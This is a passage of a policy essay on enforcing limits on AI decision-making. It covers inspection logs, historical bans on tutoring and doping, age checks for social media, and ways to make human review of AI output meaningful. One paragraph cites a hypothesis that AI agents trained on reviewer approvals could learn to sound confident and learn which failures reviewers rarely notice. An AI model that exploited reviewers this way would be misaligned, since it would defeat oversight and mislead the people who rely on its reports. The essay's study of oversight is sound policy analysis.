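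Averages can hide abuses. In 1860 the bleachers' defenders cited an establishment where the monthly average never exceeded 12½ hours a day. Graham replied that people there could still have worked 48 or 60 hours at a stretch. An agency could similarly report a respectable average review time even if its staff approved hundreds of refusals in the last hour before a deadline, so the inspector needs to see the individual entries.

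Some laws already require such records. Since October 2025, California employers have had to keep data from automated employment-decision systems for four years. American lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months and give specific reasons for a refusal. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, including those for hiring and dismissal, to keep logs for at least six months and put competent people in charge of oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until as late as December 2027.

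Horner could simply walk into a factory, but an American safety inspector generally needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object first to a neutral official. A statute on AI records should give firms that chance and require them to preserve the records in the meantime.

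### Software has no lit windows

A mill running after hours was easy to detect, because passers-by could see its lights and hear its engine, and hundreds of workers knew when they had gone home. It is harder to detect that an insurer has replaced its doctors with software. Its building and letterhead look the same, the computers may be in another country, and a patient cannot tell whether a doctor or a program refused her treatment.

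New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there in 2024 and found audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, and nobody outside the firm can see whether it decided honestly.

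Horner could not rerun a day at the Ashworths' mill, but an inspector can test an AI system by submitting invented claims and checking how it decides them. She can also require the firm to send a copy of each log entry to an independent archive as the decision happens, which makes later editing easy to detect. Neither method helps if the firm runs a second system that it never registered.

The better remedy is a rule that outsiders can check, like the one Parliament chose in 1850. For example, the law could cap an official at 40 refusals a day and require each refusal letter to show her name, the date and a number from 1 to 40. A letter numbered 41 would prove a breach. If the agency sent 400 refusals in her name in one day and used each number ten times, an advice charity that compared ten of those letters would have about two chances in three of finding a repeated number. The agency could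 invent officials, but the inspector could check the names against the payroll.

A limit like this is cruder than a duty to consider every claim carefully, and it would sometimes delay an official who could properly decide 50 claims in a day. Mill workers accepted a similar loss when they gave up two hours a week for a limit that owners could not easily evade. The limit on officials would also miss small operators, such as a landlord who uses a chatbot at home to reject tenants. An inspector could catch her only by searching her home or reading her messages.

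## Enforcing against individuals without watching everyone

A landlord who uses a chatbot at home to reject tenants is as hard to catch as a tutor who teaches a child at the kitchen table, because neither has premises to inspect or a payroll to check. Governments have tried to stop private tutoring anyway. South Korea tried under a military dictatorship and then under the democracy that followed it, and one-party China has tried most recently.

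### The race for university places

Many South Korean families pay for after-school lessons, often at private academies called hagwons, to get their children into one of a few leading universities. If 1,000 pupils compete for 100 places, 100 get in whether everyone takes lessons or nobody does. But if only one pupil gives up lessons, she will probably lose her chance of a place to someone who kept taking them.

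Edaily's *Eight in Ten Seoul Parents Feel Burdened by Tutoring Costs* (December 2026) reported that more than 80 per cent of Seoul parents who pay for tutoring felt stressed by the cost, but fewer than 5 per cent planned to spend less. Parents trapped in this spending would give these answers, though some may simply think the lessons are worth the strain.

The race also does harm outside the classroom. The Korea Times' *Korea's birthrate could have been 28% higher without private education competition* (2026) reports a study estimating that competition over status makes children so expensive that families have fewer of them. Nobody has observed South Korea without this competition, so the 28 per cent depends on the study's assumptions. Jones (2026), in *South Korea's Education System Is Not Producing the Workers Its Economy Needs*, argues that pupils do extremely well in tests, but employers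 still struggle to find the skills they need because so much effort goes into winning places at a few universities. If Jones is right, tutoring is close to a contest for a fixed number of university places that does little good for anyone else, and liberals have most reason to limit contests of that kind.

### South Korea's ban of 1980

General Chun Doo-hwan took power in South Korea in 1980 and banned private tutoring almost at once. According to the Cato Institute's *You'll Never Guess What South Korea Frowns Upon*, he wanted to give poor children a fairer chance and spare parents the expense. Tutors risked prosecution, and officials threatened to dismiss parents who held government jobs.

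Lessons continued in secret, and tutors charged extra for the risk. Suppose a tutor who would normally teach for 300,000 won a month has a 2 per cent chance each month of a 3 million won fine. She needs another 60,000 won a month to make up for it. A rich family can pay that, but a poorer one may have to drop out, which defeats one of the ban's aims. Even people at the top of the education system broke the ban. In 1998 the president of Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious, resigned when the public learned that his wife had arranged tutoring for their daughter's entrance exam.

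The government relaxed the ban in stages. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Private Education Thrives on Fear*, it decided to let pupils attend academies in the holidays and let university students give lessons. Later, academies could teach pupils all year. In 2000 the law still barred most other people from tutoring, with penalties of up to a year in prison or a fine of 3 million won. Nobody knows how much the ban reduced spending, because the official survey of tutoring costs began only in 2007.

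The Constitutional Court struck the law down in April 2000, using a version of the proportionality test. The judges accepted the government's aims but objected that the law banned tutoring in general and then listed exceptions, so it caught harmless lessons along with extremely expensive ones. They thought the legislature could instead target excessive fees, or lessons from professors who might influence admissions. *On the Legal Reasoning Involving Private Education in the Constitutional Court*, a comparison of the court's tutoring decisions, finds that in 2000 the judges treated private education as a matter for individuals to decide, with the state intervening only in exceptional cases.

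### Closing at ten o'clock

Local governments took a narrower approach and limited when academies could teach. Academies in Seoul must close from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., while some other regions let older pupils stay later. Pupils and parents face no penalty, but authorities can suspend an academy that breaks the rule, or close it permanently if it keeps offending.

The Constitutional Court upheld such limits in 2009 and 2016, over dissents. The limits were easier to defend than the old ban because they left the rest of the day free and applied to businesses. But according to the comparison of the decisions, the judges had also become more paternalistic, now accepting that the state could protect children's sleep and save parents from wasting money on lessons. Mill exempted children from his harm principle, so a liberal can accept protecting children's sleep more easily than protecting parents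 from wasting money.

In 2009 the government began paying people who reported illegal tutoring, including academies that taught too late at night. Some informants made a living from the rewards by filming with hidden cameras, and private schools opened to train them. The payments reduced the need for inspectors, but they gave strangers a reason to follow children home from their lessons.

Some teaching moved to rented flats and the internet. Choi and Cho's *Evaluating the Effects of Governmental Regulations on South Korean Private Cram Schools* (2016) found that the 10 p.m. limit did not significantly reduce the time or money families spent on tutoring, and that high-school pupils turned to other kinds of lessons. One reason may be that as parents grow more anxious about competition, they tend to buy more expensive lessons instead of more hours, according to research described in Edaily's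 *Parents Anxious about Falling Behind* (2026). A closing time does not limit the hourly price.

| Year | Total spending (trillion won) | Pupils who took lessons | Monthly spending per pupil, including those without lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 20.0 | 77% | 222,000 won |
| 2015 | 17.8 | 69% | 244,000 won |
| 2024 | 29.2 | 80% | 474,000 won |
| 2025 | 27.5 | 76% | 458,000 won |

Consumer prices rose by about half between 2007 and 2025, so spending per pupil grew considerably even after inflation. The fall in 2025 partly reflects a shrinking school population. *Tutoring Costs Fell by 1.7 Trillion Won* (Kim, 2026) reports that pupils who still took lessons spent a record 604,000 won a month. In families earning at least 8 million won a month, 23.2 per cent of pupils spent a million won or more, compared with 1.4 per cent in families earning under 3 million. The fall may not last. In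 November 2026, The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (2026) reported that tutoring costs had risen 7.1 per cent for households with unmarried children, although their disposable income had fallen 2.9 per cent.

### China's ban of 2021

In July 2021 China's Communist Party and government ordered companies that taught school subjects to children in the first nine years of school to become non-profit. The order stopped local officials from licensing new companies, barred the companies from raising money on the stock market, and prohibited lessons at weekends and in school holidays. Since October 2023, people who run unlicensed tutoring businesses have faced fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

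By late 2022 the number of companies teaching these subjects in person had fallen from about 124,000 to fewer than 5,000, according to the education ministry. No measure in South Korea after 1980 had a comparable effect on the visible industry. But some tutors kept teaching in homes, and the ministry warned officials about tutors who posed as housekeepers or live-in nannies.

Teaching in secret also makes lessons more expensive. A teacher who wants 300 yuan an hour can charge 20 pupils 15 yuan each, but has to charge a single pupil all 300. Inspectors can easily find the large, cheap classes, so a ban may remove those first and leave the expensive private lessons.

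It is hard to say what has happened to total spending on tutoring since the ban, because China publishes no annual survey of what families pay, as South Korea does. The Chinese Society of Education put the market at more than 800 billion yuan in 2016. Company accounts are a poor substitute for a survey. Revenue at New Oriental, one of the largest firms, fell from $4.3 billion in the year to May 2021 to $3.0 billion two years later, then rose to $4.9 billion by 2025, but much of that came from older pupils, preparation for study abroad, and selling goods online.

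China's harsher ban closed more businesses, but there is no good evidence that it ended the competition for university places. The universities still had the same number of places, and families still wanted them. A liberal state could not copy the method, because China's legislature did not vote on the order and no Chinese court could strike it down. In South Korea, the court found the old ban too broad but did not fault its aim of relieving families. The closing time imposed later was lawful but had little measurable effect.

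### Athletes who report where they sleep

Top athletes accept much closer monitoring than a tutor would. Drugs can leave the body quickly, so testers have to arrive without warning. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, athletes in the main testing group must report in advance where they will sleep each night and where they train. They must also choose a place where testers can find them for one hour every day. Three missed tests or reporting failures within 12 months normally bring a two-year ban, even if the athlete never took a drug.

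French sports unions and about a hundred athletes challenged the rule as a violation of private life. The European Court of Human Rights upheld it in *FNASS and Others v. France* (2018). The judges accepted that the rule intruded seriously on athletes and their families, but thought weaker rules would make doping more dangerous to health and more unfair to honest competitors.

Even this monitoring misses most doping. Laboratories usually find banned drugs in 1 to 2 per cent of samples. Ulrich and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, questioned more than 2,000 athletes at two events in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone's birthday. Depending on the day of the month, about a third then answered a harmless question, to which half would say yes, and the rest answered whether they had doped in the past year. Nobody else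 knew which question an athlete had answered, so a "yes" was not a confession. If $d$ is the share who doped, the share of all answers that are "yes" is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,d.$$

If 46 per cent of all answers are "yes", about 44 per cent of athletes have doped. Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 44 per cent of athletes at the World Championships in Daegu and 57 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha had doped. *Hidden Figures* (Petróczi and colleagues, 2022) used another anonymous method at the same events and estimated about 21 and 11 per cent, so the true figures are uncertain. Tests count samples while surveys count people, but this alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between their results.

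A legislature could use the survey method to estimate how many people evade a limit on AI without identifying any of them. The reporting rule is a much worse model because it covers a small group of people who compete for public prizes and can leave the testing group by retiring. People who use AI to plan a holiday or write to a friend aren't competing, and they would have no similar way to leave a system that monitored their private lives.

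### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies face penalties of up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so, but children and parents face none, as CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* explains. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026).

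Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The report warns that the number of accounts is not the number of children, because one child may have several accounts and some accounts were no longer in use.

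The effect on children was smaller. In a study of more than 4,000 children and families, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in three months. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. A smaller study in New South Wales, described in Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*, also found more than 85 per cent of under-16s still on the platforms.

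Some use may have become harder for parents to see. In the larger study, parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 knew less about their children's social media use than before. But an early rush to smaller apps soon faded, according to eSafety's *Log 201 Document Set* (2026). Holt (2026) reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*.

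Many children did not have to evade anything. Among parents whose child still had an account, two-thirds said the platform had not yet asked the child to prove their age. Where platforms did check, they often used software that estimates age from a face, which is least reliable for children close to 16. One platform had allowed an average of 24 attempts a day before the regulator objected, according to FBC News. If a 15-year-old has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is

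$$1 - 0.8^{24} \approx 99.5\%.$$

With five attempts, the most that eSafety considers good practice, the figure is still 67 per cent. The software checks the same face each time, so real attempts are not independent and these figures are probably too high.

Children also look at what their friends do. In *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed 746 Australian teenagers four months after the law took effect. Only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, and they would need to see about two-thirds complying before they thought it worthwhile. Those who obeyed could seem out of touch, according to Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here* (2026). Professional hockey players faced a similar problem before the league required helmets, but the league could see who was wearing one. Encouragingly, the share of children in eSafety's study who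 felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent.

### What age checks cost everyone else

A platform that has to find children must also check adults. Some platforms logged out every Australian user and made them pass an age check before returning. Others use software to detect signs of youth in what people do online. Australian law bars platforms from making a government identity document the only way to prove age and requires them to delete the information they collect for age checks.

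These safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it. In 2025 hackers who broke into a contractor used by the messaging service Discord may have obtained identity documents from about 70,000 people, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. The regulator now wants platforms to require stronger evidence, such as a bank or identity check, from users they still suspect of being underage after a face scan. This would catch more children but also require more people to hand over sensitive records.

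On 3 November 2026 Australia's High Court began hearing two challenges to the law. One challenger, Reddit, argues that the law raises problems of privacy and political expression (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The other, the Digital Freedom Project, argues that it denies young people the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution.

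The regulator, eSafety, recognises that a bullied child may not ask for help if she could lose her account by doing so. It therefore does not tell platforms that a child who complains is under age. A limit on private AI use would need a similar protection for anyone who reports a harmful chatbot.

### Why policing private AI use needs surveillance

Australia's law requires a platform to find out only a user's age, but a ban on letting AI make personal decisions would depend on what someone asked, what the system answered and what the person did next. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. To tell whether she delegated the decision or only wanted a second opinion, an official would have to read the conversation and then find out how she made up her mind.

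| Method | What someone would have to examine | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan accounts at AI companies | Every user's conversations | Use a foreign service |
| Monitor phones and computers | Nearly everything people do on them | Use another device |
| Test letters and essays for AI writing | Private documents, with some false accusations | Reword the text |
| Pay informants | Life at home | Hide AI use from family and friends |

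People can also download AI models and run them on their own computers. No company then has a record of the conversation, so the state would have to monitor the device itself.

Automated scanning would still subject most people to scrutiny. By the estimate from Sharma and colleagues cited earlier, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 in which a user systematically left moral judgement to the AI. Software that found all of these but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag about a million innocent conversations. Officials would have to read about a hundred innocent conversations for every real case, or punish people without checking. Either would fail the liberal test against general surveillance.

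### Duties on providers, schools and employers

There are far fewer AI providers than users, and inspectors can test providers' products without reading anyone's messages. For example, a law could require chatbots sold for schoolwork to guide pupils through a problem before giving the answer. An inspector could open an account, submit homework questions and check whether the chatbot did this. The provider would not need to know who its customers were, because the rule would apply to all of them. If the rule covered only children, the provider would have to check ages, which would bring back the privacy problem. Pupils could still switch to a general chatbot, so the rule would change what most people use by default but would not stop anyone determined to avoid it.

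Schools can protect the fairness of their marks without knowing what pupils do at home. If marks come only from supervised exams taken without AI, a pupil gains none by having a chatbot write her homework. This would remove some of the pressure on parents who dislike AI for schoolwork but let their child use it. However, timed exams are a poor test of the skills needed for long projects, and some disabled pupils need software to write. Families would also still compete in other ways. South Korea's university entrance exam is strictly supervised, and families spend heavily on preparing for it.

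An employer can check its own systems for AI use in the few decisions that the law reserves for humans. The law should not let it search employees' phones or personal accounts. An official could still copy a disability claim into a private chatbot at home, but the agency can allow only certain staff to download files, and it can investigate signs of a leak. The agency would miss some cases, and a legislature should accept this rather than extend inspections to people's homes.

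The landlord is the hardest case because she is an individual with power over others. A law could let rejected tenants demand her reasons in writing and sue if she discriminated, whether she used a chatbot or decided herself. A court enforcing the law would need the tenant's application and the landlord's written reasons, but not her private conversations.

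## Making human review more than a signature

Most laws on automated decisions require human review rather than banning or taxing the software. A person must examine what an AI system proposes and be able to change it. Legislators like this requirement because firms keep most of the savings, somebody stays accountable, and nobody has to understand how the system works. Courts are also likely to accept it, since few limits on delegation are milder.

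A signature doesn't show whether the person who signed has read the file. Reviewers may trust the machine too readily, or lack the time and information to question it. After years of approving its output, they may no longer be able to do the work themselves. Some are there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

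### What the laws require

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A firm that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, a technology office shared by London's boroughs, points out that human review both determines whether the rule applies and is a duty under it. Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a firm can try to escape the duty by claiming that a person was involved all along.

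Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated every fraud alert before the company blocked a driver. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the court had no example of staff speaking to a driver before deciding whether to block him permanently. Jacob Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, explains that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated, even though people had supposedly checked them.

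The EU's Court of Justice addressed another way of avoiding Article 22 in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as lenders did here, because a low score nearly always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would not be able to. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object. In a 2025 case described in Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court added that firms must explain the procedure they actually applied, so that people can understand which of their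 data the firm used and how, and a reviewer needs at least the same information.

The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by a digital rights group, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped this proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still need the European Parliament's agreement.

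Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the makers of high-risk systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
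- stop the system.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face, two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, the article doesn't specify a number of reviewers or a minimum review time, and a system can comply even if its overseer never overrules it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

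Britain loosened its rule on solely automated decisions through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on them took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement". Firms may now make most such decisions as long as they inform the person, hear her objections, and let her contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The old restriction survives mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Public Law Project had objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the bill would remove an existing right for all decisions not based on sensitive data.

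The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it requires people to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may define the term by regulations that Parliament must approve, so a future government could decide that a quick glance is enough. The test is easier for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have opened the file but never did would satisfy the law. A liberal should object, because a restriction should bind the state at least as strictly as it binds a bank.

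### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

By 2023, many American states required a company doctor to review an insurer's medical refusals. That year, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, an insurer with 18 million customers, conducted these reviews. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

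One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

The table shows what slower reviews would have required, assuming that a reviewer works about 333 hours in two months and costs $150 an hour.

| Time per refusal | Total time | Full-time reviewers | Cost over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
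| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than one | $15,000 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 hours | 60 | $3 million |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 75 | $3.75 million |
| 30 minutes | 150,000 hours | 450 | $22.5 million |

Cigna's dashboards allowed doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later report by the same newsrooms, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group. Doctors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

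Paying reviewers to spend five minutes on each refusal would cost about $22.5 million a year, or $1.25 per customer, but the refusals saved Cigna much more. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If the other refusals saved as much, the whole system saved more than $240 million a year. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, checked by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims until it could refuse them without anyone reading them.

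An insurer that went back to reading the files would therefore pay more claims and have to charge higher premiums than its rivals. Customers comparing prices couldn't see that its doctors were more careful. The former Cigna executive who developed the system said he had built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, and other executives said versions existed throughout the industry. Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so mistakes would cost it little. Under these conditions, if the law requires only that a doctor make the decision, doctors will tend to sign without reading the files. An insurer that wants its doctors to read them needs a rule that binds its competitors too.

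Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payments, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. The executive who developed the system said that it identified only claims Cigna had a right to refuse. The speed of the refusals shows that doctors did not review the claims, but nobody has published the share that were wrong, so we can't tell whether most patients deserved payment. At least one patient, Nick van Terheyden, did. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

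### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Cigna's doctors had no time to find errors, but reviewers with more time miss many too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers had put mistakes into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw only sound advice.

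Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified only 20 per cent correctly, and very experienced ones 46 per cent. Both studies included far more errors than a good system would make, so reviewers might be even less alert in ordinary work.

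An older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests why. He asked 181 recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés, giving some of them better AI advice than others. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI made worse judgements. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the poorer AI stayed critical and improved with practice.

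People don't always defer, however. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of an AI's predictions. When the AI was confident, people made less effort, yet they still gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore approve the AI's mistakes or overrule it when it is right.

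### Why better AI makes review harder

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call one part of the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that careful review becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose that checking a case costs a reviewer effort she values at €1, that a check always finds any error, and that she earns a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI errs in one case in ten, checking raises her chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €10. If it errs in one case in 1,000, the bonus must be at least €1,000, and she will collect it almost every time whether she checks or not. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if $p$ is the AI's error rate, the expected payment under any simple bonus of this kind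 must be at least

$$\frac{C}{p},$$

where $C$ depends on how much effort the employer wants. More elaborate bonuses can slow this growth, but no payment based only on the accuracy of the final decisions can stop it. Professional pride may keep some people careful for less. Otherwise, the employer may put off adopting the better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people awake, or let the review lapse.

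Reviewers may also lose skill when they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and the clinics performed many more examinations after introducing AI, so tiredness may explain some of the fall.

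*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much unaided work people need to keep such a skill. Let $\pi$ be the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ the rate at which people learn from handling its failures and $\gamma$ the rate at which they forget. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}.$$

If $\varphi$ is twice $\gamma$, people must handle 71 per cent of all cases when the AI fails in 20 per cent, and 91 per cent when it fails in only 5 per cent. Handling 91 per cent would remove most of the reason for buying the AI. The paper's figure for radiology is similar, at more than nine cases in ten. But the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. If checking a correct answer teaches them half as much as handling a failure, the requirement at a 5 per cent failure rate drops to 49 per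 cent. A legislature shouldn't write either number into a statute until someone has measured how people in that job learn.

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, combine these problems. A reviewer can read a chatbot's single answer, but an agent may plan, edit files and call other programs faster than anyone can follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers design agents for speed and accuracy and leave users to approve one step after another until they stop paying attention. It adds that users get less practice at the work, so they understand less of what they are approving.

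Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired reviewer who approves whatever sounds confident will teach the system to sound confident. Systems might also learn which failures reviewers rarely notice. This loop is a hypothesis, and the paper draws mostly on other people's studies. The paper argues more persuasively against the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives users pages to judge for themselves, while an agent takes actions that are sometimes irreversible.

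### What a law can require

A **minimum review time** for each refusal would have made Cigna's batches illegal. Compliance is easy to check from logs, but a reviewer can open a file and wait without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also looking for patterns, such as reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer for more complicated cases. They acknowledge that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use them to judge performance. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. The law should therefore forbid employers from using the records to reward speed.

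A time limit also needs a **cap on caseloads**, like the limit of 40 numbered refusals a day described in the discussion of inspection. Otherwise, managers can assign more files than anyone could read and blame the reviewers for falling behind. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, which would reduce fatigue and help reviewers keep their skills. But a cap can create queues. An agency that needs 75 reviewers and has money for only 40 will make people wait, so the legislature has to fund enough reviewers to do the work it requires.

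**Planted errors** have the best theoretical support. Yin and colleagues propose inserting cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers for those they catch. If 2 per cent of cases are planted and each catch earns €50, a careful reviewer earns an average of €1 per case, which compensates for the effort of checking however rare real errors become. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. They have reason to, since Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

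Planted errors also measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Someone who decides 40 cases a day would meet about 50 planted errors in three months. If she caught 30 of them, her true detection rate would probably be between 46 and 74 per cent, which is precise enough to justify retraining but not dismissal. The method fails if reviewers learn to recognise the fakes. Employers must also use invented claimants, or stop the refusal letters before they go out, so that no real person receives a deliberately wrong refusal.

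Reviewers may do better if they **decide before seeing the AI's answer**. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Deciding first also leaves a record of how often people and the software disagree. But reviewers must then do all the work by hand, and someone who has committed to an answer may defend it stubbornly, a real danger given the overconfidence Agarwal and colleagues found. A sensible compromise is to require this first decision in a random tenth of cases, which would also keep reviewers in practice.

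**Published reversal rates** let outsiders compare firms. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee chair pressed Cigna by citing a group of refused requests for advance approval, about 80 per cent of which were overturned. But these rates are easy to misread. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 5,000 patients appeal and 4,000 win. The insurer has lost 80 per cent of the appeals, yet it can truthfully say that only 4 per cent of its refusals were reversed. Neither figure shows how many of the other 95,000 refusals would have been reversed on appeal. The law should require both figures to be published and a random sample of refusals to be decided again by independent doctors.

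Personal responsibility gives a reviewer a reason to refuse to sign, but it can also leave her taking the blame for errors she couldn't prevent. A heavy penalty for every missed error would lead sensible people to avoid the job. The law should hold her responsible only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise, the executive who sets the caseload should be responsible. Since 2016, British banks have similarly had to name senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. The law should also protect the reviewer from dismissal for overruling the software. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep anyone who profits from an approval out of the reviewer's job.

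### When the human decides worse

Someone wrongly refused a benefit is no better off because a person made the mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people. Requiring a person to decide every case may therefore harm the people the rule is meant to protect.

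Requiring human review only for refusals, as Arizona's insurance law does, avoids much of this harm. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but mistakenly approves 95 claims that deserved refusal. Total errors rise from 50 to 115, but wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 20. The insurer and its other customers pay for the 95 mistaken approvals, and a legislature can reasonably accept that expense when someone wrongly refused could lose her treatment or her home.

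This doesn't work where both kinds of mistake are grave. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI's cancer diagnosis can kill the patient, and one who wrongly overrules an all-clear can cause needless surgery. If accuracy is the only reason for review, a staged trial like Utah's can show when to drop it. Where review also serves accountability, as it does for prison sentences, citizens may reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions.

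Careful review also takes time, and a delay can hurt a patient as much as a refusal. A statute could treat a claim as approved if no reviewer has refused it within, say, 30 days. An insurer that employed too few reviewers would then lose money, and patients would not have to wait for it to hire more.

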